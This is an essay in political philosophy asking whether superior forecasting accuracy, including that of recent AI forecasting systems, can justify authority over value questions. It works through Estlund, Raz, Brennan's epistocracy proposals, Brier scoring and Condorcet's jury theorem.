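# Can Predictive Accuracy Justify Authority over Value Questions?

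## The basic argument and its terms

The argument from accuracy is that a person or system should decide because it judges better. In Plato's version, the most famous, philosophers should rule because they know what is good for the city. The argument has returned to public debate because forecasting teams, statistical models and, lately, AI systems predict the results of many decisions better than most people can. The dispute is over how far that skill supports a right to decide for others, especially on value questions. These are questions about what ought to be done or aimed at, which forecasts of outcomes alone cannot settle.

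A surgeon tells a patient that an operation would raise the chance of living another five years from four in ten to nine in ten. The surgeon has made hundreds of such estimates, and they have generally proved accurate. The patient understands and believes the figures but refuses the operation. Under English and American law, a competent adult can normally refuse treatment, and a surgeon who operated anyway would commit a wrong however sound the estimate was. The political philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, traces a doctor's right to treat people mainly to their consent, not to the doctor's expertise.

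Lack of knowledge does not fully explain why the surgeon must stop. It may be one reason, since a surgeon who knows survival rates may not know how much the patient dreads a long convalescence, or how much the patient values a few good months at home. More knowledge would close that gap. But suppose the surgeon has known the patient for thirty years and can tell that the refusal is a mistake by the patient's own standards. Most people would still say that the surgeon may argue and plead but may not operate.

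Politics is only partly like this case. As Estlund points out, most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so any authority governments have must rest on something else. People have long been tempted to base it on expertise.

### Three premises and four ways to resist them

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
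2. Some people or systems judge more accurately than the rest which answers are better.
3. Whoever judges more accurately should decide.

Therefore those people or systems should decide.

This version of the argument is modeled on three tenets that Estlund set out in *Making truth safe for democracy* in order to attack them. His third tenet is weaker than premise 3. It holds only that political knowledge is "a strong moral reason" for giving power to those who have it, and other reasons can outweigh a strong reason. The weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that accuracy counts for something when a society settles who decides. Many people who reject rule by experts could accept that conclusion.

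A critic can deny that value questions have correct answers, or accept that they do but deny that anyone is reliably better at finding them. Premise 2 is also ambiguous, since "judges more accurately" may refer to facts or to values, and skill at judging one may not carry over to the other. A critic who accepts that some judge even values more accurately can still reject premise 3 by arguing that being correct doesn't entitle anyone to rule.

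Denying that value questions have correct answers appeals to democrats because, if there is nothing to know, nobody can claim to know it best. Estlund finds this motive in the work of Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory (the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions). Arrow rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because it could justify government by an elite. On views of this kind, a vote expresses a preference, as ordering soup does, rather than an opinion about the common good that could be mistaken.

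Estlund needs only a very thin notion of moral truth: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Rejecting even this means denying that anything is just or unjust, which few people will do to keep experts out of office. The denial would defeat the argument for expert rule, but also the objection that experts ought not to rule, because that is a value claim too. It does little for democracy, since it removes one argument for elite rule without supplying any for majority rule. Estlund calls it a "deep and exotic business" and a poor basis for a case that ought to persuade ordinary citizens.

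One reply to the argument is that nobody has reliably better judgment. On Estlund's reading, Socrates held that the wise have a special claim to rule, but avoided the authoritarian conclusion by denying that anyone was wise enough. In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), the political philosopher Daniel Viehoff objects that denying such differences fits poorly with ordinary political practice. People criticise politicians for bad judgment and choose between candidates partly on that basis, which makes little sense if no one's judgment is better than anyone else's.

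Evidence can settle the question, at least for facts. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts and checked which came true. As the economist Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the experts did barely better than random guessing. But Tetlock later found a small group with real and lasting skill, whom he called superforecasters. Credentials were therefore weak evidence of accuracy, much weaker than records of past forecasts. The second premise still holds for facts if "some people" means people with strong forecasting records. What such a record can prove depends heavily on how it is kept.

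### Scoring a forecast

Predictive accuracy is how closely a person's or system's forecasts match what happens, measured over many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster states a probability, *p*, between 0 and 1 that an event will happen. The score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

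| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an 80% forecast should miss one time in five. The average over many forecasts is much more informative, and because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If 80% of the events in a series happen, a forecaster who says 80% each time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who exaggerates to 95% averages about 0.18, and one who hedges at 60% averages 0.20. In general, if events of some kind happen with frequency *q* and the forecaster always answers *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can bring the first term down to zero by answering *q*,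 but cannot reduce the second without some way to tell the events apart.

Each of these calculations needs an actual outcome, recorded as 1 or 0. On 4 November 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, the forecasting company Good Judgment compared its superforecasters with the betting site Polymarket on 16 Senate races, although Alaska was still counting votes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports averages of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that Mary Peltola would win Alaska. If Dan Sullivan won, the averages would be 0.108 and 0.130. The forecasts were the same in either case, but their accuracy had no final value until Alaska finished counting.

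A forecast of an election in Alaska can be scored once the state finishes counting the votes. Suppose instead that a minister asks whether a new dialysis unit matters more than a new school. Forecasters can predict how many years of life the unit will add, how exam results will change and whether voters will be pleased, and each of those predictions can eventually be scored. But no later event shows whether the unit matters more, so there is no outcome to record as a 1 or a 0. Even a poll that finds most people content with the choice can be used to score only a forecast of contentment. The minister's question may still have a right answer, but nobody can earn a Brier score for answering it, and other ways of checking moral accuracy are harder to find.

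On questions that do resolve, the best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running test. By October, on Harford's figures, the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on the test's index, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, where perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. (The Brier scores are roughly 0.097 for both leaders and 0.138 for the public.) The superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that a sports database can resolve some of the test's supposed real-world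 questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and machines more directly. In its newest results, published on 1 December in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

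Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they adopt a policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems still fell short of top superforecasters. A defender of the argument from accuracy can reasonably treat this gap as temporary, and the objection from values does not depend on it.

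### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morals reason about what is the case and then, without explaining the step, start to say what ought to be. Philosophers still argue over how to read the passage, but the usual lesson is that purely factual statements cannot entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do unless a value premise is added.

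Suppose a health authority is considering closing a rural maternity ward. A perfect forecaster reports that closure will save £3 million a year, add forty minutes to the average journey and lead to one more death every two years. To decide whether to close the ward, the authority also needs a view on what the money could do elsewhere, how much a death weighs against those uses, and whether it is fair that people in remote places bear the risk. The forecaster may have excellent views on these matters, but its forecasting record is no evidence that it does.

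Many political disputes are mainly about facts. Two parties may both want less crime but disagree about what reduces it, and a good forecast can then resolve most of the disagreement. Hume's gap is no obstacle once people share the value premise. The habits that make someone a good forecaster, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes, may also help with moral questions, but this is a guess about psychology that a Brier score cannot confirm. Even people who share goals seldom agree on how much of one to give up for another, and policy choices often involve such trade-offs.

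### Believing an expert and obeying one

Even if someone did judge values better and everyone could see it, Premise 3 would still need a defence, because "authority" can mean two things. A person has epistemic authority when others have reason to *believe* what they say because they are more likely to be right. Practical authority is a right to *decide* for others, so that the decision itself gives them a duty or a reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example of epistemic authority. A surgeon has plenty of epistemic authority over a patient, but no practical authority until the patient consents.

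An authority can also bind people who know better than it does. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers then have a duty to obey it, including a traffic engineer who knows that 60 would be just as safe. The engineer need not believe that the legislature chose well. Philosophers call this kind of reason content-independent because it comes from who issued the rule and how, not from the rule's merits. Estlund gives a more serious example. When a jury acquits in a properly run trial, a neighbour who is sure the defendant did it still has a moral duty not to carry out a private punishment.

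The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three ideas about political authority that often appear together: moral permission to make and enforce rules, the power to create duties by making rules, and a right to rule that others must respect. Legitimacy, the moral permissibility of holding and using power over people, belongs with the first. It is distinct from the quality of the results, since a usurper may govern well and an elected council may badly mismanage a budget it had the right to set.

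Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer "she may give orders" from "she knows best" without a further premise. A defender of the argument can still supply that premise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has made the most developed attempt to explain how good judgment can support authority.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his or her will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their standing by serving the people under them. The conception has two conditions, and both must hold.

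Accuracy bears on the condition for authority known as the normal justification thesis. The thesis holds that one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to him or her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons independently. Swimmers, for example, already have reason to stay out of dangerous currents, and a lifeguard reads currents better than they do. This does not entitle the lifeguard to order them about for the lifeguard's own convenience.

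The lifeguard example also shows why Raz thinks an authority's directive should replace, or "pre-empt", the subject's own judgment. Suppose the red flag is up on a hundred days and is a mistake on five of them. A swimmer who always obeys it misses five safe swims. A swimmer who obeys only when the flag seems right will swim on some of those five days, but also on some of the ninety-five dangerous ones, because the swimmer lacks the skill to tell them apart. The benefit comes from obeying as a policy, so the duty to obey holds even on days when the lifeguard is wrong.

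Superior knowledge is only one way to meet this condition. Drivers have reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, and an authority can help them do so by picking a side, even if it knows nothing they don't. The condition can also hold for one person and fail for another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz allowed that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, though most citizens would be. A theory that ties authority to relative accuracy therefore supports authority over some people on some matters, rather than a general right to rule.

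Under the independence condition, no one has authority over matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, even if obedience would produce better choices. Choosing whom to marry is the obvious example. An aunt who is very good at judging couples may know that her nephew is about to choose badly, and her advice is worth hearing, but this gives her no authority to choose his wife. The same applies to a patient who refuses surgery. The patient might do better by obeying, in which case the surgeon satisfies the normal justification thesis, but the independence condition explains why the surgeon still may not operate.

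Raz's two conditions raise the question of how many political decisions fall on the patient's side of that line, but they don't answer it. Few people mind letting engineers choose the voltage for household sockets. Whether a country should accept slower growth for a more equal distribution of income seems different, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about which side of the line it falls on. Harford gives a modest reason for people to keep doing some of the work even where a machine does it well. He argues that much of the value of a forecasting exercise comes from making experts and decision makers think a problem through together, which someone who simply asks for the number misses.

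### Zagzebski on belief

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge and religion, extended this structure from action to belief. On her account, another person's belief has authority for someone who conscientiously judges that adopting it is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. She also keeps pre-emption, so the fact that the authority believes something replaces one's own reasons on the point instead of being weighed alongside them. If a patient's own reading suggests a 60% chance of recovery and the specialist says 90%, the patient should move to 90%, not to a compromise of 75%.

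For Raz, authority depends on whether the subject would in fact do better by obeying, whatever the subject thinks. Zagzebski instead makes it depend on the subject's own conscientious judgment, so that epistemic authority derives from the trust people place in their own faculties. An expert cannot acquire it over somebody who has thought carefully and concluded otherwise. She extends the account to moral and religious belief, which makes it useful to someone who wants to say that a moral expert deserves deference. But the account covers only what to believe, and a person can accept another's moral judgment completely while denying that the other may enforce it.

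Pre-emption is the contested part. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all other reasons has no way to notice when an authority is badly wrong. Forecasting contests give some support to each side. In the Metaculus results that Wilson reports, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points, so adding weaker opinions to good ones can make a forecast much less accurate. But the better result still came from combining ten bots' forecasts rather than deferring to one.

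### Who can recognise the expert?

Critics of Raz doubt that his account fits democracy. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects to Raz's view that democracy is justified by its tendency to reach sound decisions. For example, a foreign administrator who governed a country more wisely than its own parliament would seem to pass the normal justification thesis, but few would say that the inhabitants therefore owed the administrator obedience. A follower of Raz can answer that, in matters of self-government, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. That may be right, but then whether the administrator has authority depends almost entirely on the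 independence condition rather than on the administrator's accuracy.

Viehoff accepts much more of Raz's account. He grants that there are political experts and that an expert's directives can bind people by making up for those people's unreliability. But this works only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the issue. Someone who cannot tell whether raising interest rates is wise may be no better at telling which of two disagreeing economists to trust. Viehoff argues that in a society with deep disagreements, citizens will either have no reason to adopt a policy of following any expert or have reason to follow different ones, so no expert will have authority over them all.

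Published forecasting scores weaken this objection on questions of fact. A citizen who knows no economics can still read a table of results, and a long public record makes it easier to identify the better forecaster than the better policy. No such table exists for value questions, so Viehoff's objection still applies to them in full.

Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that expertise should help determine who fills an office whose authority rests on other grounds. He rejects the first claim for politics and denies that experts have a right to office. But on his view, voters may still prefer competent candidates, and those who design institutions may write selection rules with competence in mind.

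## Giving better-informed citizens more votes

Viehoff allows people to consider competence when they choose who should hold office, while epistocracy applies a test of competence to the voters themselves. In its pure form, epistocracy is rule by those who know more. Most of its present-day defenders want a milder system that keeps elections but gives informed citizens more weight than uninformed ones.

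### From Plato's ship to a simulated public

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has learned navigation, they deny that anyone can teach it, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. The comparison works best if everyone on board wants to reach the same port, because skill in navigation can't settle a disagreement about the destination.

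John Stuart Mill wanted nearly all adults to vote, but in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he proposed giving educated people extra votes, a system called plural voting. Occupation would serve as a rough guide to education, so a foreman might have more votes than a labourer, and anyone could instead qualify by passing an examination. Mill would not let the educated have enough votes to pass laws in the interest of their own class. He granted that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight but added that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is", a line Estlund (2007) uses as the epigraph to *Democratic Authority*. Britain gave some graduates a second vote, for separate university seats in Parliament, until an Act of 1948 abolished those seats.

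The political philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known modern defender of epistocracy. His *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) discusses a voter exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. People who failed could not vote until they passed. In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Mulligan would instead extend the suffrage as widely as possible and weight each vote by the voter's competence. Under an expert veto, everyone votes as now, but a body of experts can strike down laws, though not make them. The blog 200 Proof Liberals (2020) describes an "enfranchisement lottery" in which officials would draw an electorate at random and pay its members to study before voting.

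Brennan's most original option is "government by simulated oracle". Everyone votes, even children. Each voter also gives some demographic information and takes a short quiz on political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had answered the whole quiz correctly, and that estimate decides the matter. The result may therefore be one that most voters rejected.

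### What would an informed public want?

The method behind the oracle comes largely from political scientist Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Althaus used American election surveys that measured people's political knowledge and opinions. For each issue, he estimated how opinion varied with knowledge among people with similar demographic traits. He then recalculated the public's opinion as if everyone had the top knowledge score and nothing else about them had changed.

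In a hypothetical country, half the people live in towns and half in the countryside, and the government proposes a fuel tax.

| | Share who are well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Countryside | 20% | 40% | 20% |

In an ordinary referendum, the tax gets 42% and fails. If a voter exam limits the vote to the well informed, it gets 61%, partly because well-informed people are more likely to live in towns. The simulation avoids that distortion by giving the two halves of the country equal weight and assuming that everyone is well informed. The tax then gets 55% and still passes.

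Althaus found that simulated informed opinion differed systematically from actual opinion. This matters because one defence of democracy assumes that uninformed voters' errors cancel out. If 98% of voters guess at random between two candidates and 2% know which is better, the better one wins by about 51 to 49. But if the 98% favour the worse candidate by 52 to 48, that candidate wins.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan uses a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions about the economy. The public was much more worried than the economists about matters such as foreign trade, immigration and spending on foreign aid. Caplan then estimated what the public would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, race, sex and so on. These estimates still differed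 from the public's actual beliefs by most of the original gap. He concluded that voters are systematically wrong about which policies will get them what they want. Brennan, who relies on both studies, argues that this makes voters worse than ignorant about economics, because people who knew nothing would err in both directions.

Caplan's conclusion depends on treating the economists' consensus as the truth, which is more reasonable for the effects of a tariff than for whether its benefits justify its costs. Both studies also depend on their controls. Nintil's *In Defense of Brennanian Epistocracy* points out that Althaus and Caplan controlled for demographic factors, unlike some critics of this research. If economists liked free trade only because they were well paid, comparing them with other well-paid people would reveal it.

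Statistical controls cannot remove the influence of traits that nobody measured. Ingham and Wiens's *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* gives the example of affluent social circles in which knowing the candidates' positions is a mark of sophistication. People in these circles learn more about politics, but they may also pick up one another's cultural attitudes and ethical beliefs. In a statistical model without data on friendships, the friends' influence will appear as an effect of knowledge. In the fuel tax example, the well-informed townspeople may support the tax because they understand its effects, or because people who follow politics closely in towns tend to care more about the climate. In the second case, the oracle would assign a minority's values to the whole country as if they resulted from being better informed.

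People also can't check the oracle's answer the way they check an election forecast, because the fully informed public never votes, so there is no result to compare it with.

### Acceptable to all qualified points of view

Estlund accepts much of the case against voters. In a 2006 exchange with Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, he did not dispute that economists might know best, but he objected to inferring that they should therefore get more votes. This inference is the expert/boss fallacy. He considered repairing it with the premise that whoever knows best what should be done may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was correct. Few non-Catholics would accept that, and the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

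Estlund proposes instead that political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A view can be qualified without being true, but not every view that someone holds is qualified. An atheist's doubts about the Pope's authority would count even if the Pope did know God's will, whereas a Nazi's objection to racial equality would not. Estlund doesn't specify exactly which views qualify. The requirement rules out giving people power because of their supposed expertise whenever others could reasonably doubt that they have it.

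Accuracy still matters on this view. Estlund argues that if fairness were democracy's only merit, a coin toss would serve just as well, since it also gives everyone an equal chance of affecting the result and costs much less. People object to government by coin toss because they expect voting to produce at least somewhat intelligent decisions. Democracy therefore needs to do better than chance in a way that everyone with a qualified point of view can recognise. A council of the wise might be more accurate, but democracy is the most accurate procedure that meets the acceptability requirement.

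Estlund argues that Mill's scheme fails this test, even though hardly anyone denies that education improves political judgment. His demographic objection is that the most educated group also differs from everyone else in wealth, race and other ways, and the resulting biases could do more harm than the education does good. Caplan replied that he had controlled for such traits. Estlund agreed that this was wise, but said it would be hasty to assume that the known biases were the only ones. He claims only that a reasonable citizen could suspect hidden biases, not that they exist, and that this suspicion is enough for the scheme to fail.

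Ingham and Wiens turn this suspicion into a general point about selection. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe statins to patients already at high risk. Political knowledge could work the same way. Suppose voters start with a 60% chance of voting correctly, which knowledge raises by 10 percentage points and strong partisanship lowers by 20. If 80% of informed voters are strong partisans, against 20% of the uninformed, then the informed vote correctly 54% of the time and the uninformed 56%, even though knowledge improves each informed voter's chance of voting correctly.

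Nobody knows the real figures. Ingham and Wiens point out that finding them would require an agreed record of which votes had been correct, and people disagree about that. They conclude that there is no good reason to expect informed voters to choose better or worse than the general public.

### Brennan's right to a competent electorate

Brennan's defence begins with three imaginary juries. One ignores the evidence, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these verdicts should be enforced, even if the defendant is guilty and most other juries are conscientious. He generalises this into the competence principle. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that are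 made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. Elections lead to decisions with such effects, and those who lose cannot simply opt out.

The principle is meant to avoid the expert/boss fallacy by only denying power to the incompetent, without granting it to anyone for being an expert. It leaves open who, if anyone, should have that power instead. Similarly, a patient can object to an operation by an untrained surgeon without believing that trained surgeons may operate on anyone they like.

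Brennan concedes, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would fail Estlund's requirement, because reasonable people will disagree about what belongs on it. Suppose one candidate would help the economy but weaken civil liberties, while the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A citizen who cares far more about liberty could reasonably deny that she needs to understand economics to choose between them. Excluding her for not knowing economics would depend on a judgment about how much the economy matters relative to liberty, which is a value question.

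Brennan replies that universal suffrage is worse. Democracies already exclude children with an arbitrary age limit that some reasonable people reject, and few regard this as a grave injustice. Brennan thinks a well-run exam would be about as unjust as a voting age. He considers rule by incompetent majorities a more serious injustice, comparable to enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He adds that democracy may fail Estlund's own test. It seems reasonable to object to universal suffrage on the grounds that competent people should make important decisions competently, and showing that elections do better than chance does not answer that objection.

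This last point is strong, because Estlund never fully specifies which objections count. The jury analogy is weaker. A court can question a dozen jurors and replace a bad one with little burden on anyone, but examining an entire electorate would be expensive and would let whoever wrote the questions exclude opponents. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan recognises the danger of abuse, admits that nobody knows whether exams would improve policy, and suggests starting with a trial in one relatively uncorrupt state, such as New Hampshire.

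An exam would also enforce only part of the competence principle. It could test what voters know, but the principle also requires them to be morally reasonable, and a well-informed racist would pass. The principle applies to each decision separately, and someone who passed the exam in March could still vote carelessly in November.

If poor or minority citizens failed a voting exam more often, Brennan would blame the injustices that held them back, not the exam. He compares the exam to requiring surgeons to have medical degrees, which is not unjust merely because fewer people from oppressed groups can get them. But patients from those groups still benefit from qualified surgeons, whereas citizens who lose the vote lose a means of making politicians attend to their interests.

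The simulated oracle does better against the demographic objection. 200 Proof Liberals ranks it first, the lottery second and ordinary democracy behind both, because the oracle and the lottery would give advantaged voters less additional influence than they have now. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Brennan likewise argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and that the case against the others rests on doubtful empirical assumptions. The oracle can weight a group that seldom votes or scores badly on quizzes by its true share of the population, but it cannot correct for hidden differences between the informed and uninformed members of the same group, which is the version of the problem that Ingham and Wiens describe.

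### Does the objection defeat every epistocracy?

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that hidden biases can undermine some epistocratic schemes but denies that they undermine every such scheme. Education may correlate with helpful traits as well as harmful ones. If graduates in some country were measurably less racist than everyone else, the demographic evidence would strengthen the case for giving them more votes.

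He also argues that a mere suspicion of unknown biases is not a reason to reject unequal voting, because any electorate might have them, including one made up of all adults. A country has to use either equal or unequal voting, so an objection that applies to both does not favor either. Estlund can answer that equal voting is the natural default when nobody can show that a departure from it would help. This answer is plausible, but it rests on a case for equality rather than on accuracy.

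Lippert-Rasmussen's other examples show how widely epistocracies can vary. In a society of committed Nazis with a small decent minority, Estlund's requirement would not prevent the minority from ruling the majority, because Nazi objections do not count. More realistically, voting weights could vary by subject, with judges' votes counting for more in a referendum on criminal justice and teachers' votes for more in one on schools. Everyone might then have extra influence over something. An official would have to decide which subject each question belonged to, but some questions would belong to more than one, such as a proposal to pay for schools by closing prisons.

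Lippert-Rasmussen has his own objection to the argument from accuracy, which applies even when everyone can see who the experts are. People often work harder to carry out a decision they helped make. If they obeyed the experts' ideal policy only grudgingly, it might achieve less than a second-best policy that the public had chosen and carried out willingly. Letting the experts impose their policy would then be a mistake, even though they were right about which policy was best.

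Viehoff cites these doubts about Estlund's strategy as a reason to look for another one. His own argument, that citizens cannot agree on which expert to obey, does not depend on a rule about qualified points of view. He argues that people who cannot make a shoe can still choose a good shoemaker, because they can tell whether a shoe fits, but that they have only their own moral judgment for assessing someone's record on moral questions.

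A society might avoid the problem if its citizens customarily obeyed people with some visible mark, such as a university degree, without asking why. Viehoff doubts that this would work for long. Once degrees brought power, ambitious people would get them without becoming any wiser, and citizens who obeyed out of habit would have no way of noticing that a degree was no longer a good sign of wisdom.

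This is a good argument against a duty to obey experts simply because they are experts. It is weaker against plural voting, since citizens may have other reasons to obey the law and the extra votes would only help decide who makes it. But Viehoff suspects that people's reason to obey officials depends partly on having chosen them as equals. If that is right, plural voting could improve the laws but weaken the duty to obey them.

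### Expertise inside a democracy

Landa and Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that we don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy, because elections can already combine them. In a representative democracy, a few hundred elected people make the laws on behalf of the citizens, and a well-designed system can make those lawmakers unusually competent.

Electing legislators can lead to better-informed decisions, partly by changing how legislators behave once in office. A voter among millions has almost no chance of affecting the outcome, so has little reason to study the issues, but a legislator in a chamber of a hundred may well cast the deciding vote. Legislators also lose their jobs if the public dislikes the results. These incentives would work even if legislators were no abler than anyone else at first, so nobody has to agree on who the experts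 are. Elections may also select abler people and, over several rounds, remove those who prove biased. By contrast, the graduates to whom Mill would give extra votes would keep them however badly they used them.

The argument requires voters to judge results. Landa and Pevnick think this is much easier than judging policies, since people can tell that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it. That is true, but voters also have to work out whether the government is to blame. Brennan cites research by the political scientist Andrew Healy, who found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that they are describing what good institutions could achieve, not what existing legislatures are like.

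They also criticise a popular compromise in which citizens choose the ends and officials find the means. Suppose voters instruct a legislature to minimise the loss of innocent life, and it responds by banning both handguns and abortion. Many voters would be outraged, because they regard bearing arms or controlling their reproductive lives as an end in itself and never agreed to trade it away. To prevent this, citizens would have to rank all their ends in advance, which is about as demanding as making the policies on their own.

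In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey proposes a "limited epistocracy", which would give some decisions outright to expert institutions, each confined to its own subject, such as public health or climate science. This avoids having to identify experts in politics as a whole, since scientific communities already have standards for judging their own members. For example, she imagines merging the US National Weather Service with FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so that a forecast of an emergency would trigger FEMA's powers without action by a governor or president.

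Jeffrey does not count an agency set up by an elected legislature as epistocracy, because its authority is only delegated. She wants institutions whose right to decide comes from their knowledge. Her main existing example is the World Trade Organization, which ruled on the European Union's ban on seal products. But governments joined the organisation by treaty and agreed to its procedure for settling disputes, so their agreement explains its authority better than its expertise does. The disaster agency raises a different problem, because even after a meteorologist estimates that a town has a 30% chance of flooding, someone still has to decide whether that is high enough to order an evacuation.

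Jeffrey worries that citizens cannot argue with experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, some people kept to traditional burial practices that spread the virus. They had no good grounds for disputing the epidemiology, so the authorities treated their resistance as a failure to comply. Jeffrey proposes that expert bodies issue only directives that leave citizens several workable options. A health agency might, for instance, allow several safe forms of burial and let families choose the one that best respected their dead. This would preserve much of the benefit of expertise, but the agency would still decide which options to offer.

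### Can a crowd be more accurate than an expert?

So far the argument has mostly granted that experts judge better than the public, but a group can be more accurate than any of its members. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet gave conditions for this in his 1785 jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, each voter has the same chance of being right, and their errors are independent. If that chance is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

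If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, adding up the probabilities of getting 51 to 101 correct votes shows that the majority is right about 98% of the time. The number of correct votes averages about 61 and usually stays within about five of that, so it seldom falls to 50. This majority is much more accurate than a lone expert who is right 80% of the time, and even a majority of 17 such voters would be slightly more accurate than the expert.

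The theorem also applies to groups of experts, so it does not by itself favour equal votes. A majority of nine independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will also be right about 98% of the time. If each voter's accuracy, *p*, were known, the best rule would weight votes in proportion to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A voter who is right 80% of the time would get about 3.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. This rule is a precise version of Mill's proposal, but it needs a figure for each voter's accuracy, which nobody can supply when the question is whether a country should prefer growth to equality.

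Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the 101 voters:

| How often each voter is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 60%, errors independent | 98% |
| 55%, errors independent | 84% |
| 51%, errors independent | 58% |
| 45%, errors independent | 16% |
| 40%, errors independent | 2% |
| 75% on seven issues in ten, 25% on the other three | 70% |

When individual accuracy falls below 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Caplan believes this is roughly the situation on economic policy. In the last row, voters share their mistakes. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but on three issues in ten a misleading campaign or a common prejudice leads most of them to the wrong answer. The majority is then almost always wrong on those three issues and almost always right on the other seven, so the expert is right more often,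 and adding voters would not change that.

Estlund sees "fatal obstacles" to applying the theorem to real democracies and claims only modest accuracy for them. Landa and Pevnick explain why it isn't safe to assume that each voter is right even 51% of the time. Parties and interest groups spend heavily to sway voters who would otherwise choose at random, and their success depends on money and targeting as well as on being right. But experts can share mistakes too. If nine economists learned from the same textbook, their agreement may be little better as evidence than one economist's opinion.

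The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a different case for the crowd in *Democratic Reason*. She draws on a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, people look for the best solution to a problem by improving on one another's suggestions. The best searchers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. A more varied group is more likely to include someone who can improve on the solution where others are stuck, and under certain conditions it outperforms a group of the best searchers. Landemore concludes that epistocracy fails by its own standard, because the group as a whole is the most reliable judge.

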